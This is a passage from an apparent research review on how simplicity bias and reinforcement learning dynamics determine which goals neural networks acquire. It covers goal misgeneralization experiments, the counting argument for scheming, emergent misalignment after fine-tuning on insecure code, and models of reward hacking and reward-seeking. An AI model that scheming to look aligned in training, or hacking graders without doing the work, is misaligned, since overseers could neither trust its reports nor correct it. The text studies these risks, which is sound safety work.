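where c is a small constant. The planner that ignores its reward needs only the policy and a few fixed instructions, so its pair has a complexity of at most about K(π) + c. It is therefore close to the simplest pair possible. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a few instructions, so simplicity cannot distinguish a goal from its exact opposite.

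The result has two weaknesses. First, it assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the preferred pair is a single symbol. Second, Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the pair people would consider correct is more complex than the contrived ones. They reason that human irrationality takes a lot of information to describe. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which it cannot get from observation.

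The network's beliefs, or world model, are another unknown. According to *General agents contain world models* (2025), planning finds a policy from a world model and a goal, while inverse reinforcement learning finds the goal from a policy and a world model. The paper's own method finds the world model from a policy and a goal. Each method needs two of the three, so none of them can recover the goal or the world model from the policy alone.

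Researchers studying a neural network have more information than someone watching a stranger, because they know the training reward and can inspect the weights. But they can't tell from the training reward whether the agent in the corridor learned to seek doors or red walls, and inspecting the weights helps only after they decide which part of the network counts as the reward.

### Simple given which concepts?

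The complexity of a goal depends on what is already available for describing it. Suppose a program for recognising doors takes 50,000 bits and one for recognising red takes 100. If both must be described from scratch, "go to the red end" is a much simpler goal than "go to the door". But if a network already has 1,024 features, including one for doors and one for red, ten bits are enough to specify either feature, so the two goals are about equally simple. K(door) is far larger than K(red), but the conditional complexities K(door | features) and K(red | features) are about the same.

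Anyone arguing that training favours simple goals must therefore specify when the network acquires its concepts. The full 50,000 bits count against the goal if the network learns to recognise doors only to reach them, but only the last ten bits count if it needs to recognise doors for other reasons. The bound on mutations has the same form, because it uses the complexity of the new phenotype given the current one.

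*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* adds that discussions of simplicity usually cover only the goal and leave out the rest of the weights that produce the goal-directed behaviour. The prior over functions depends on all the weights. "Win at chess" is a short goal, and a short program could in principle find perfect moves by searching every possible game. But no network could carry out that search, and compression software would probably find little pattern in the moves. So a goal that is short to state can correspond to a function that is complex by every practical measure. The polynomial measure that Zhang and colleagues propose also applies to a network's function on a given set of data, so one goal could have different scores in different environments.

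### Measuring goal-directedness

Several groups have tried to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores an agent by how much better one can predict its choices by assuming that it pursues a particular reward than by guessing at random. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and cheese is on one side. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction based on the cheese has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets the maximum score, 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it. This is the ambiguity of sign again, though MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give avoidance a negative score.

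This measure can be used with the definition based on the best reward, and it supports the grouping in the corridor. If all four situations are equally common, an agent that always goes right when the cues conflict scores 0.35 for the equal reward and 0.13 for either the door or the red end. In the two training situations alone, the agent scores 0.69 for all three rewards.

The reward that best explains an agent's behaviour may also be narrower than the one it was optimised for. MacDermott and colleagues computed optimal policies for a small gridworld and enlarged the rewarded region from one square to four. The score for the true reward fell, because reaching a larger region is weaker evidence of aiming for it. The score for the best-fitting reward stayed high, because the agent went to the nearest rewarded squares, and a reward for only those squares predicted its path better. The scores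 also depend on which variables the reward can use. If rewards can depend on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude from problems like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They ask, for instance, how to distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it by a certain margin. The corridor example partly supports them, because the observer can choose among groupings. But once the observer has chosen one, the number of weight settings in each group is a matter of fact, as is the number of sequences that fold into each RNA structure.

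A different difficulty is that an agent may fail because it lacks ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model's performance with what it could achieve by making full use of its abilities, which they estimate from separate, smaller tasks:

score = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result).

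A model scores 0.5 if it builds a 16 cm tower from two blocks when random stacking would give 15 cm and full use of its ability would give 17 cm. Most of the language models that Everitt and colleagues tested in early 2025 scored below 1 on some tasks. The models measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. The researchers point out that training models to keep answers short could explain some of the missing effort. Because the prompt sets the reward in advance, this method can show how fully a model pursues that goal but not which other goals training has given it.

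Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied both the behaviour and the internal representations of the language model GPT-OSS-20B as it navigated grids to a goal square. In grids with a key but no door to unlock, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it closer to the key. A test without keys would have missed this behaviour, which illustrates how much a definition of the phenotype based on all inputs depends on the inputs tried.

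They also trained a small classifier to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map, and so were 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid. This suggests that many mistakes came from a poor map rather than a different goal, although some matches would occur by chance because two of the four moves are often optimal in an open grid. The evidence that this map steers the model is weaker than the evidence for the cheese channels. Changing the activity at a single layer, at the positions where the classifier read the map, did not change the model's moves. Changing it across all layers at once did, but only at certain positions in the text.

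## Which goals does a bias toward simplicity make training likely to find?

If several goals earn about the same reward in training, a bias toward simplicity should lead training to the goal that fills the most weight space, whether or not the designer intended it. A maze agent that always finds cheese in one corner could learn to seek cheese or to go to the corner. Going to the corner is probably simpler, but it is a proxy goal, meaning it earns high reward in training but differs from the intended goal elsewhere.

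The inference from simplicity bias to likely goals has three premises: that agents with different goals can earn nearly equal reward, that some of these goals fill far more of weight space than others, and that training tends to find the goals that fill more. The evidence for these premises is uneven. Experiments with simple agents show that an agent pursuing a proxy goal can earn almost full reward. Random sampling of weights shows that some functions have vastly more volume than others, but those studies examined Boolean functions and image labels, not goals. Comparisons between SGD and random sampling suggest that training finds functions roughly in proportion to their volume, but only in small classification tasks and with clear exceptions.

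An early forum post, *Bias towards simple functions; application to alignment?*, applied the idea to a future version of Apple's assistant Siri. If a user asks for a story, Siri could copy one from the internet or kidnap an author and force them to write one. The post predicts copying, because the instructions for it are shorter, but notes that this is hard to make precise because the length of the instructions depends on the language they are written in. A goal that is short to state, such as winning at chess, can also lead to complicated behaviour, so a capable enough system might kidnap an author to produce the best possible story.

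### Agents that learned a proxy

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) presented the first experimental demonstrations of agents that competently pursue the wrong goal. One agent learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end.

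Agents collected the coin much more often when it was placed randomly in 2% of the training levels. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed the training coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, and the agent then found coins anywhere. A bias toward simplicity can explain these results too. Many policies go right in most levels and happen to collect the few displaced coins, but "go to the coin" is simpler than nearly all of them. The same bias can favour a proxy in one training set and the intended goal in a slightly different one.

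Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) got the same result in a simplified maze. An agent can read colour from a single pixel but needs several to recognise a shape, so a preference for colour fits a bias toward simplicity. Neither study measured how much weight space each preference fills.

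How often agents encounter something during training may also affect which goal they learn. In a game where keys open chests and only opening chests earns reward, agents trained with few keys learned to collect keys for their own sake. When keys were plentiful, they went out of their way to gather more than they could use. Langosco and colleagues suggest that this happened partly because the agents came across keys more often than they opened chests. That may make collecting keys easier to learn, even if it is no simpler to describe.

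Two parts of the CoinRun agent learned different proxies. The part that estimates future reward gave its highest values next to the wall at the end of the level. The part that chooses moves learned to go right. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it did so in all 114 trials. Both proxies are simple, so we could not have used a general preference for simplicity to predict which part would learn which.

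### How often must the cues come apart?

Real training data will usually contain some cases in which the proxy and the intended goal conflict. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) first proved that training may still produce an agent that pursues the proxy if these cases are rare. Suppose that rewards range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner then gets an average reward at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training stops once the average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible, it may stop at this agent. The theorem makes no assumption about which goals training is more likely to find, so it shows only that this is possible.

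They then trained agents in three small grid worlds and varied the share of conflicting levels from 0.001% to 10%.

| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy | Share of conflicting levels at which standard training learned the intended goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese in the corner | reach the cheese | reach the top-left corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | about 1% |
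| Keys and chests | open chests | collect keys | about 10% |

Below these shares, agents trained the standard way kept their skills but pursued the proxy, even though the intended goal earned slightly more reward. The two goals therefore don't have to earn exactly equal reward for agents to learn the proxy. The required share depends on the task, since 2% made a large difference in CoinRun.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried methods that look for levels where the agent's reward falls far short of the best possible, a gap called regret, and train on those levels more often. An agent that heads for the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so these levels soon make up more of its training. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods produced agents that sought the cheese, even when it was outside the corner in only 1% of the original levels. The most advanced method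 worked in all three environments even at 0.001%, but it relied on a program that calculated the best possible reward for each level. With a rougher estimate, it did worse than standard training in the keys and chests environment.

This comparison comes close to a direct test of reward against frequency. Every method used the same network design, so each policy had the same frequency among random weights. The methods differed in how much reward agents lost by pursuing the proxy, and that was enough to change which goal the agents learned. If the proxy was more frequent among random weights, a larger difference in reward overcame that advantage.

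### More data can lead past the intended goal

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of when a network should switch from a simple cue to a more complex one. They treat learning as a way to compress the training labels. The total cost of a model is

bits to describe the model + N × average extra bits per example,

where N is the number of examples and the extra bits correct the model's errors. As with free energy, simple models have the lowest cost when examples are few, and accurate ones when they are many.

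Suppose a simple cue points to the wrong label in 10% of examples. Correcting for this takes about 0.47 bits per example. A cue that is always right but takes 1,000 more bits to describe gives a shorter total description after about 2,100 examples. If the simple cue is wrong in only 1% of examples, the correction takes 0.08 bits per example and the switch comes after about 12,400 examples. Rare conflicts therefore delay the switch, which fits the results in the grid worlds. The calculation also implies that enough training should eventually produce the intended goal. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that training agents for much longer on cheese on a dish helped only slightly.

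Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, which networks had to classify as smaller or greater than 5. The digit's shape was the reliable cue, and its colour was a simpler cue that worked only in some settings. A small watermark could predict the label better than the shape, but using it meant memorising many patterns. As the number of examples grew, networks switched from colour to shape in one set of tests, and from shape to watermark in another. Across all tests, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

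With more training data, a network can therefore learn to use the intended cue and then switch to another. A moderate amount of data may work best if the most accurate cue in training will fail later.

In this theory, Marty and colleagues measured a cue's complexity by how much error a network accumulates while learning that cue alone. The experiment is good evidence that one can predict which cue a network will use from how quickly it learns each one separately, but it does not show that quickly learned cues take up more of weight space. The theory also considers only models that use one cue at a time, while the networks shifted gradually and used both cues near the switching point. These networks classified images, and it is uncertain whether agents switch goals in the same way.

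### The argument from the number of goals

In the debate about scheming, people apply the same inference to much more capable systems. Moving the cheese exposes an agent that seeks the corner, but a schemer behaves well in training to gain influence later, so it would go to the cheese wherever it was. Training reward might therefore not distinguish a schemer from a model with the intended goal.

Hubinger argues in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) that training would favour the schemer. He assumes that training is thorough enough to leave only models that behave perfectly, and compares these models to three people who all follow the Bible. A model with the intended goal built in is like Jesus, who wants what God wants. A model that looks up what its designers want and does it is like Martin Luther, who wants to do whatever the Bible tells him. A schemer is like Blaise Pascal, who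 wants to avoid hell. There is only one way to be like Jesus and a few ways to be like Luther, but almost any long-term goal could motivate a schemer.

Hubinger also compares the simplest model of each kind. All three need the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so they differ mainly in their goals. A built-in goal must specify everything the designers want, whereas a schemer can have the simplest possible long-term goal. The schemer's advantage in simplicity grows as the designers' objective becomes more complex.

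Hubinger reaches the same conclusion when he assumes that the order in which a model learns things matters. He argues that early training produces rough proxies for the intended goal, and that correcting them takes many steps, each of which improves performance less than the last. Making a proxy long-term is a smaller change. A model that understands its training and has a long-term proxy would immediately behave perfectly in training, to protect its chance of pursuing the proxy later. One objection is that SGD makes only tiny changes that immediately lower the loss, so it may not make a proxy long-term.

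*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes the general form of such arguments: if there are many more Xs than Ys, one will probably get an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. In *The counting argument for scheming*, Carlsmith (2023) rejects the strict version, which infers directly from the number of possible schemers that training probably selects one, because training might favour one kind of model regardless of how many there are. Carlsmith gives more weight to a vaguer version, in which the many ways of becoming a schemer make the possibility worth taking seriously, and roughly estimates a 25% probability of scheming for models that have goals and understand their situation.

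### Counting goals or counting weights

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parallel argument with a false conclusion. A network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, out of 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that fits the examples gets most of the other problems wrong. Someone counting functions would therefore expect the network to fail on new problems, but such networks do generalise.

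Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities then depend on how one divides up the possibilities, as they did for the goals of the agent in the corridor. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, likens counting arguments about AI to the creationist claim that evolution could never find a working protein because so few sequences work. Like Salisbury's puzzle about proteins, that claim leaves out how evolution searches.

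Hubinger replied to Belrose and Pope that their parody misuses the mathematics, because one should count settings of the weights, and simple functions have more of them. Another comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* illustrates this with a network that can hold a one-megabyte program. A table of the training answers might fill half of this space and leave the other half free. A short program for addition leaves nearly all of it free, so there are about 2^4,000,000 times as many ways to fill the rest. Free sites in a genotype are counted in the same way, and this count correctly predicts that networks generalise. The parody is therefore a good reason not to treat all goals as equally likely, but it does not refute an argument based on volume in weight space.

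Whether schemers occupy more parameter-space volume than honest models depends on how many bits their goals take to specify, as well as on how many such goals there are. Suppose a million harmful goals take 40 bits each, and each bit halves a goal's frequency. Their combined share of the volume is then about 2^20 × 2^−40 = 2^−20. A single honest goal that takes 15 bits has a share of 2^−15, which is 32 times as large.

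In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes describes a case in which a bias toward simplicity would favor schemers. In his example, a program contains the words "the goal is" and takes whatever random bits come next as its goal. This program is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness. If almost any goal leads to scheming, nearly any random bits will produce a schemer, and only the honest model needs 15 bits to specify its goal.

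Byrnes's example works only if a network's goal can change while everything else stays the same. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces such networks, because keeping a planner ready for any goal takes more resources than specialising in the tasks that earn reward. If goals and skills are intertwined, most random changes to a goal will also damage the skills and lower the reward. The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied is an intermediate case, since changing the channels that tracked the cheese redirected the network only some of the time. This debate depends more on how separate goals are from skills in more capable systems than on the number of possible goals.

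The CoinRun results do not settle the question either. One commenter argued that if training could easily end at any of the countless goals that fit the data, placing 2% of the coins at random should not have helped so much. Byrnes answered that scheming is far beyond a CoinRun agent. The experiment therefore shows how training selects among goals that an agent pursues openly, but the argument about schemers concerns a different selection.

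### What scheming would cost

Even if schemers have simpler goals, those goals may take only slightly fewer bits to specify. Carlsmith points out that any capable model will already have the concept of the training objective, so making it the goal takes only a pointer to that concept. Pointing to one of 2^50 concepts takes about 50 bits, which is negligible in a network with a trillion parameters.

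But if training finds goals in proportion to their volume in parameter space, what matters is the difference in bits between the two kinds of model, not the share of the network that the pointer takes up. Fifty extra bits lower a goal's frequency by a factor of about 10^15. A schemer needs a pointer to its own goal and also has to find out what training rewards. Hubinger argues that it can work this out each time it runs instead of storing the answer in its weights. That would save bits but require extra reasoning.

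Carlsmith estimates how much computation this reasoning takes with a deliberately rough example. If a network can perform at most 10,000 steps in sequence and a schemer uses ten of them to decide to behave well, it uses 0.1% of the available steps. Storing a complex concept such as honesty might take a millionth of the parameters, so Carlsmith judges that scheming uses more resources than it saves. However, the two figures are fractions of different resources, and a model with steps to spare might lose no reward by using ten of them this way. A schemer would also have to keep checking whether it could safely stop behaving well, which could be harder than deciding to behave well.

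Hubinger agrees that schemers are slower but doubts that training will penalise slowness much, because networks barely large enough to fit their training data tend to generalise worst. That evidence is about the number of parameters, though, so we can infer little from it about whether training penalises a few extra steps of reasoning in a large network.

Even a small loss of reward could outweigh a large advantage in volume. In the Bayesian formula, a loss that is higher by 0.001 per example reduces a model's odds by a factor of e^100, or about 10^43, after 100,000 examples, which would easily outweigh an advantage of 10^15 in volume. Carlsmith similarly points out that if there were 2^100 schemers for every honest model, 100 training steps that each ruled out half of the remaining schemers would remove that advantage. But training can rule out schemers only if they behave worse than honest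 models, and Hubinger assumes in his argument that they don't.

If Hubinger is right, a schemer's goal resembles a neutral site in a genotype. Replacing one long-term goal with another would not change its behaviour in training, so small updates could make the goal drift, as a population drifts through a neutral set. Carlsmith notes that such drift would weaken the motive for scheming, because behaving well in training would no longer preserve the goal the schemer wanted to protect.

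## How does pretraining change which behaviours fine-tuning finds?

Most of the evidence for simplicity bias in neural networks comes from networks with random weights, but fine-tuning a language model starts from pretrained weights. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next word in a large collection of text, then fine-tune it on examples of the behaviour they want or by reinforcement learning. The pretrained weights already encode how people help, argue and deceive, and how writers have imagined that AI systems behave. A small change to these weights may therefore produce a behaviour that almost no random network would.

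The relevant measure is conditional complexity, which here means the length of a description of the new behaviour given the pretrained model. The same measure applies to mutations from an existing genotype. A program for flattering one's boss would be very long if written from scratch, but the pretraining data contains many characters who do this, so fine-tuning may need to change very little in the model.

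### Searching near the pretrained weights

Searching along random directions gives some idea of which behaviours lie near the pretrained weights. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta adapted a language model with hundreds of millions of weights by adjusting only 200 numbers, each of which set how far the weights moved along a random direction. The adapted model reached 90% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing.

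In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to pretrained weights, without using gradients, and checked whether the resulting models did better at particular tasks. Improvements were extremely rare around small models but common around large ones. For large models, selecting the best of many randomly changed copies and combining their answers by vote was competitive with standard reinforcement learning. Guess-and-check from random weights, by contrast, becomes impossible once there are a few dozen training images. Pretraining must therefore have moved the network to a region where useful functions are far more common.

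Reinforcement learning also seems to change pretrained weights in a simple way. Yuchen et al. (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, split the change to each weight matrix into components and found that the strongest one alone recovered over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. This held across 13 models and ten training algorithms. The component also grew so steadily that they could estimate the final change from early in training. These results would make sense if training mostly strengthens abilities the model already has, but they don't prove this, because a single component can affect the model's answer to every question.

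These studies all measure performance on tasks, not how often a small random change to the pretrained weights gives a model a different goal.

### Narrow data, broad behaviour

The most striking evidence that pretraining affects something like goals comes from fine-tuning on examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. They asked the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, for instance saying that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model gave no misaligned answers. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, even though the assistant's code was the same.

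At least two behaviours fit the original examples: writing insecure code, and harming the user in whatever way the situation allows. The examples contain only code, so they do not favour the second. But the pretraining data contain many malicious characters, and the model may need to change less to become one of them than to learn to be malicious only about code. On this account, the security class matters because it provides an innocent motive for writing the same code.

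Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) tested part of this explanation in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice. In related experiments, training on this kind of data had misaligned as many as 40% of a model's answers to unrelated questions, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to penalise it for changing its answers on other subjects. When they dropped the penalty and kept training, the model became broadly misaligned again.

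They also found that, for a given size of change to the weights, the broad solution fitted the medical data better than the narrow one. Adding noise to the weights damaged the broad solution less, as one would expect if it filled a larger region near the pretrained model. These results are the closest anyone has come to comparing the frequencies of a narrow and a broad kind of misbehaviour. But the noise tested only the immediate surroundings of each solution, so it didn't measure how many weight settings produce each one. The better fit could also be enough to explain why fine-tuning favours the broad solution.

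### Training can reward only what the model does

In reinforcement learning, the frequency of a behaviour is how often the model produces it. The model generates several attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the model never produces a behaviour, training cannot reward it, however well it would have scored.

Suppose a behaviour has a probability of 10⁻⁵ per attempt. The chance that it appears at least once in 10,000 attempts is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)^10,000, or about 10%. The reward for the behaviour doesn't affect this chance, just as a phenotype's fitness doesn't affect its discovery time.

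If pass rates on difficult problems work the same way, reinforcement learning should mainly make existing solutions more reliable. For example, a base model (one that has only been through pretraining) might solve one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 1%. Reinforcement learning might raise the first rate to 95% but lower the second to 0.1%, because the model now nearly always takes the approach that worked on the first problem. With one attempt per problem, the trained model would solve 48% on average and the base model 26%. With 256 attempts per problem, both models would almost always solve the first, but the base model would have a 92% chance of solving the second, compared with 23% for the trained model.

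Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this reversal in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *ProRL* after training a small model on a wide range of tasks for more than 2,000 steps. The trained model solved some puzzles that the base model failed however many attempts it had.

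The two results are compatible. If a solution has three steps and the base model takes each with a probability of 1%, it will take all three about once in a million attempts. But other tasks may reward the steps separately. Once the model takes each step half the time, it will find the whole solution in one attempt out of eight. Selection could reach Dawkins's beetle for the same reason. A base model's samples therefore limit the first stages of reinforcement learning much more than they limit where a long and varied training run can end.

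### How much is a head start worth?

A behaviour that does appear still has to compete with more common ones. The simplest assumption is that each behaviour grows exponentially at a rate equal to its reward. If one starts at a frequency of 10⁻² and another at 10⁻⁵, and the rarer one's reward is 0.2 higher, the rarer one gains on the other by a factor of e^(0.2t) after time t. It makes up the 1,000-fold difference in ln(1,000)/0.2, or about 35, time units. On this assumption, being rare is only a modest disadvantage.

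Actual reinforcement learning is harder on rare behaviours. In a toy model from Geodesic, an AI safety research group, the policy has one adjustable number per behaviour, and a higher number makes that behaviour more likely. Each update changes the number in proportion to

(reward − average reward) × probability of the behaviour.

The second factor appears because a behaviour contributes to the update only when the model samples it. Geodesic considers a model that can do 80% of its tasks faithfully but could always get full reward by hacking, which means satisfying the grader without doing the work. Faithful work therefore earns an average reward of 0.8, and hacking earns 1. The table shows the time until hacking is as common as faithful work in the simplest case, where the model does one or the other on every attempt.

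| Starting probability of hacking | Exponential growth | Geodesic's update rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻² | 23 | 270 |
| 10⁻³ | 35 | 2,500 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 46 | 25,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 58 | 250,000 |

Making the hack ten times rarer adds about 12 time units to the wait in the first column of times and multiplies the wait by ten in the second. The second column resembles the arrival of the frequent, where a phenotype's waiting time is inversely proportional to how often mutation produces it. These times probably overstate the wait in a real network, because behaviours in a network share weights, and rewarding one can make a similar but rarer one more likely.

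In this model, a policy always ends up hacking if training runs long enough, because the hack gets the most reward. A good starting point only delays this. In Geodesic's simulations, some policies first learned to do the work faithfully and then shifted towards hacking as training continued. With small batches, a policy that would have been safe on average sometimes sampled the hack early by chance and went on to learn it.

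When two behaviours earn the same reward, the starting point can permanently affect which one the model favours. Suppose a model fails on 97% of its attempts, succeeds in one way on 2% and succeeds in another way on 1%. The model samples the first way more often, so that way gets larger updates and becomes more common still. By the time the model succeeds on 99% of its attempts, it uses the first way on about 97% and the second on about 2%. The ratio between them has grown from two to one to about fifty to one, although neither way was ever better.

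Fine-tuning can settle by chance on a behaviour that pretraining did not make likely. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained the same small language model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order and let it choose its own reward for each answer. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, its real name. Afterwards, the runs had settled on identities ranging from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China. Zhong calls this a toy project, and a model that sets its own reward can settle on almost anything, so ordinary training should vary less. Each run also sampled only 38,400 answers, so a behaviour with a probability of 10⁻⁵ per answer would have had about a one in three chance of appearing in a given run.

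### Motives that earn the same reward

Different motives can earn equal reward, because graders usually see what a model does and not why. Geodesic extends its model to cognitive patterns, which are computations inside an AI that influence its actions. Betley (2026) argues in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* that researchers should describe language models this way, partly because it may match how training works. In Geodesic's example, one pattern completes tasks because it aims to help, another does equally well in training but behaves badly elsewhere, and a third mostly fails.

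Training removes the third pattern, and the more common of the other two takes over. The reward curves look the same either way, so a developer who watched only the training would not know which model it had produced. This gives a different answer from the counting argument for scheming, because the result depends on how often the pretrained model acts from each motive, not on how many possible goals would lead to scheming.

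Two motives may not earn the same reward, though. Geodesic suggests that a model with a scheming motive will sometimes slip and misbehave, so a faithful motive produces good behaviour a little more reliably. Training would then strengthen the faithful motive even if it started out rarer. It is unclear whether schemers would slip often enough for this to matter, and a more capable schemer should slip less.

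Geodesic stresses that toy models like these do not prove what happens in language models. It does point to experiments by Barzdukas and colleagues (2026), who fine-tuned language models to behave as a mixture of policies and then saw similar dynamics in reinforcement learning, though the mixtures were artificial. Evidence from simpler agents also suggests that training history matters. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 new environments. Salient features drove how the agents generalised, which fits the earlier finding that maze agents preferred colour to shape.

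### Could varied training favour reward-seeking?

Reward-seeking has received particular attention as a motive because it earns high reward in nearly every task. A reward-seeker works out what its grader rewards and does it. It may care about reward for its own sake or want to score well to protect some other goal, as a schemer would. A base model learns the necessary concepts from pretraining text that discusses graders, tests and AI training, but few of its attempts at a coding task probably include any thought about the grader.

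*Physics of RL* is a theoretical post about when such a rare habit could take over. It divides a model's attempts into those that reason about reward and those that do not, so the expected reward in each environment is

p × (reward when seeking reward) + (1 − p) × (reward otherwise),

where p is the probability of reward-seeking. Attempts of the second kind rely on local skills, which are habits that work in one environment. Both kinds improve with practice and could eventually become perfect. Practice at one does not improve the other, an assumption that the post itself calls probably unrealistic.

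In a single environment, a rare reward-seeking habit usually loses to local skills, the ones specific to that environment, because the model practises them far more and they catch up. Reward-seeking can win if it starts with a large enough advantage or improves quickly enough. Adding environments favours reward-seeking if reasoning about graders carries over between them and local skills mostly do not, because every environment then strengthens the same habit, while local skills have to be learned separately in each one.

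Geodesic's update rule gives a rough estimate of the effect's size. Suppose that reward-seeking starts at 10⁻³ and earns 0.2 more than local skills, but that those skills catch up after 50 time units. In one environment, reward-seeking would need about 2,500 time units to take over, so it fails. If 50 environments strengthen it at once, it needs only about 50 and just succeeds. Starting at 10⁻⁴, it would need 500 environments. The total amount of training doesn't have to grow, because if 50 environments share the original amount, each set of local skills gets a fiftieth of the practice and takes 50 times as long to catch up.

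The simulations in *Physics of RL* show the same kind of relationship. Plotting the number of environments needed for reward-seeking to win against its starting probability gives a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in starting probability multiplies the number needed by about the same factor. The result held when the environments differed from one another, provided that reward-seeking had an advantage on average and carried over at least as well as local skills did.

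The argument depends mostly on those two provisos. In a comment on the post, one reader objected that reward-seeking might depend on skills specific to each environment. Knowing that a grader rewards working code does not help a model that cannot program, so training might achieve more by improving its programming. Many other general skills and habits also carry over between environments, including arithmetic, as the same reader noted, and presumably reading instructions carefully and trying to follow them. Varied training should favour all of these over narrow tricks. It favours reward-seeking over an equally general wish to be helpful only if graders often reward something other than following the instructions, or if reward-seeking was more common to begin with.

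Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) makes this kind of reasoning more formal. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. Van der Weij and colleagues checked the framework on several training pipelines and present such measurements as a shared way to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. Researchers could use them to test the argument that varied training favours reward-seeking.

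### Measuring reward-seeking

A reward-seeker and a helpful model behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpfulness. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, changed what models believed about their graders. They made two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on invented articles, papers and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while the developer prefers ordinary loops. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies programming tasks and calculated

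grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader wants them − share when the developer wants them.

If the shares are 70% and 20%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that always writes comprehensions or ignores both parties scores zero, and one that sides with the developer scores below zero. Using two copies also rules out the possibility that the documents made the model more likely to write comprehensions merely by mentioning them.

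Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training. Gaps between other pairs, such as the user and the developer, stayed near zero, so the models had not just become more obedient. In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then could not finish its task without it. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed that graders reward honesty or finishing the task. The early version's behaviour depended on this much less.

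The method passed a reasonable check on two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to hack their rewards. In the one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average gap for comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. The other, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned hacking less deeply. The 33-point gap also means that anyone who trains gpt-oss-120b further starts with a tendency that is far from rare. It does not show what pretraining alone produces, because OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning on the model before releasing it.

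Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Awareness is not the same as reward-seeking. But a habit that appears in 5% of attempts has a better than even chance of appearing in a batch of 16, so training does not need thousands of environments to make up for its rarity. The outcome then depends on whether thinking about the grader earns more reward than simply doing the task.

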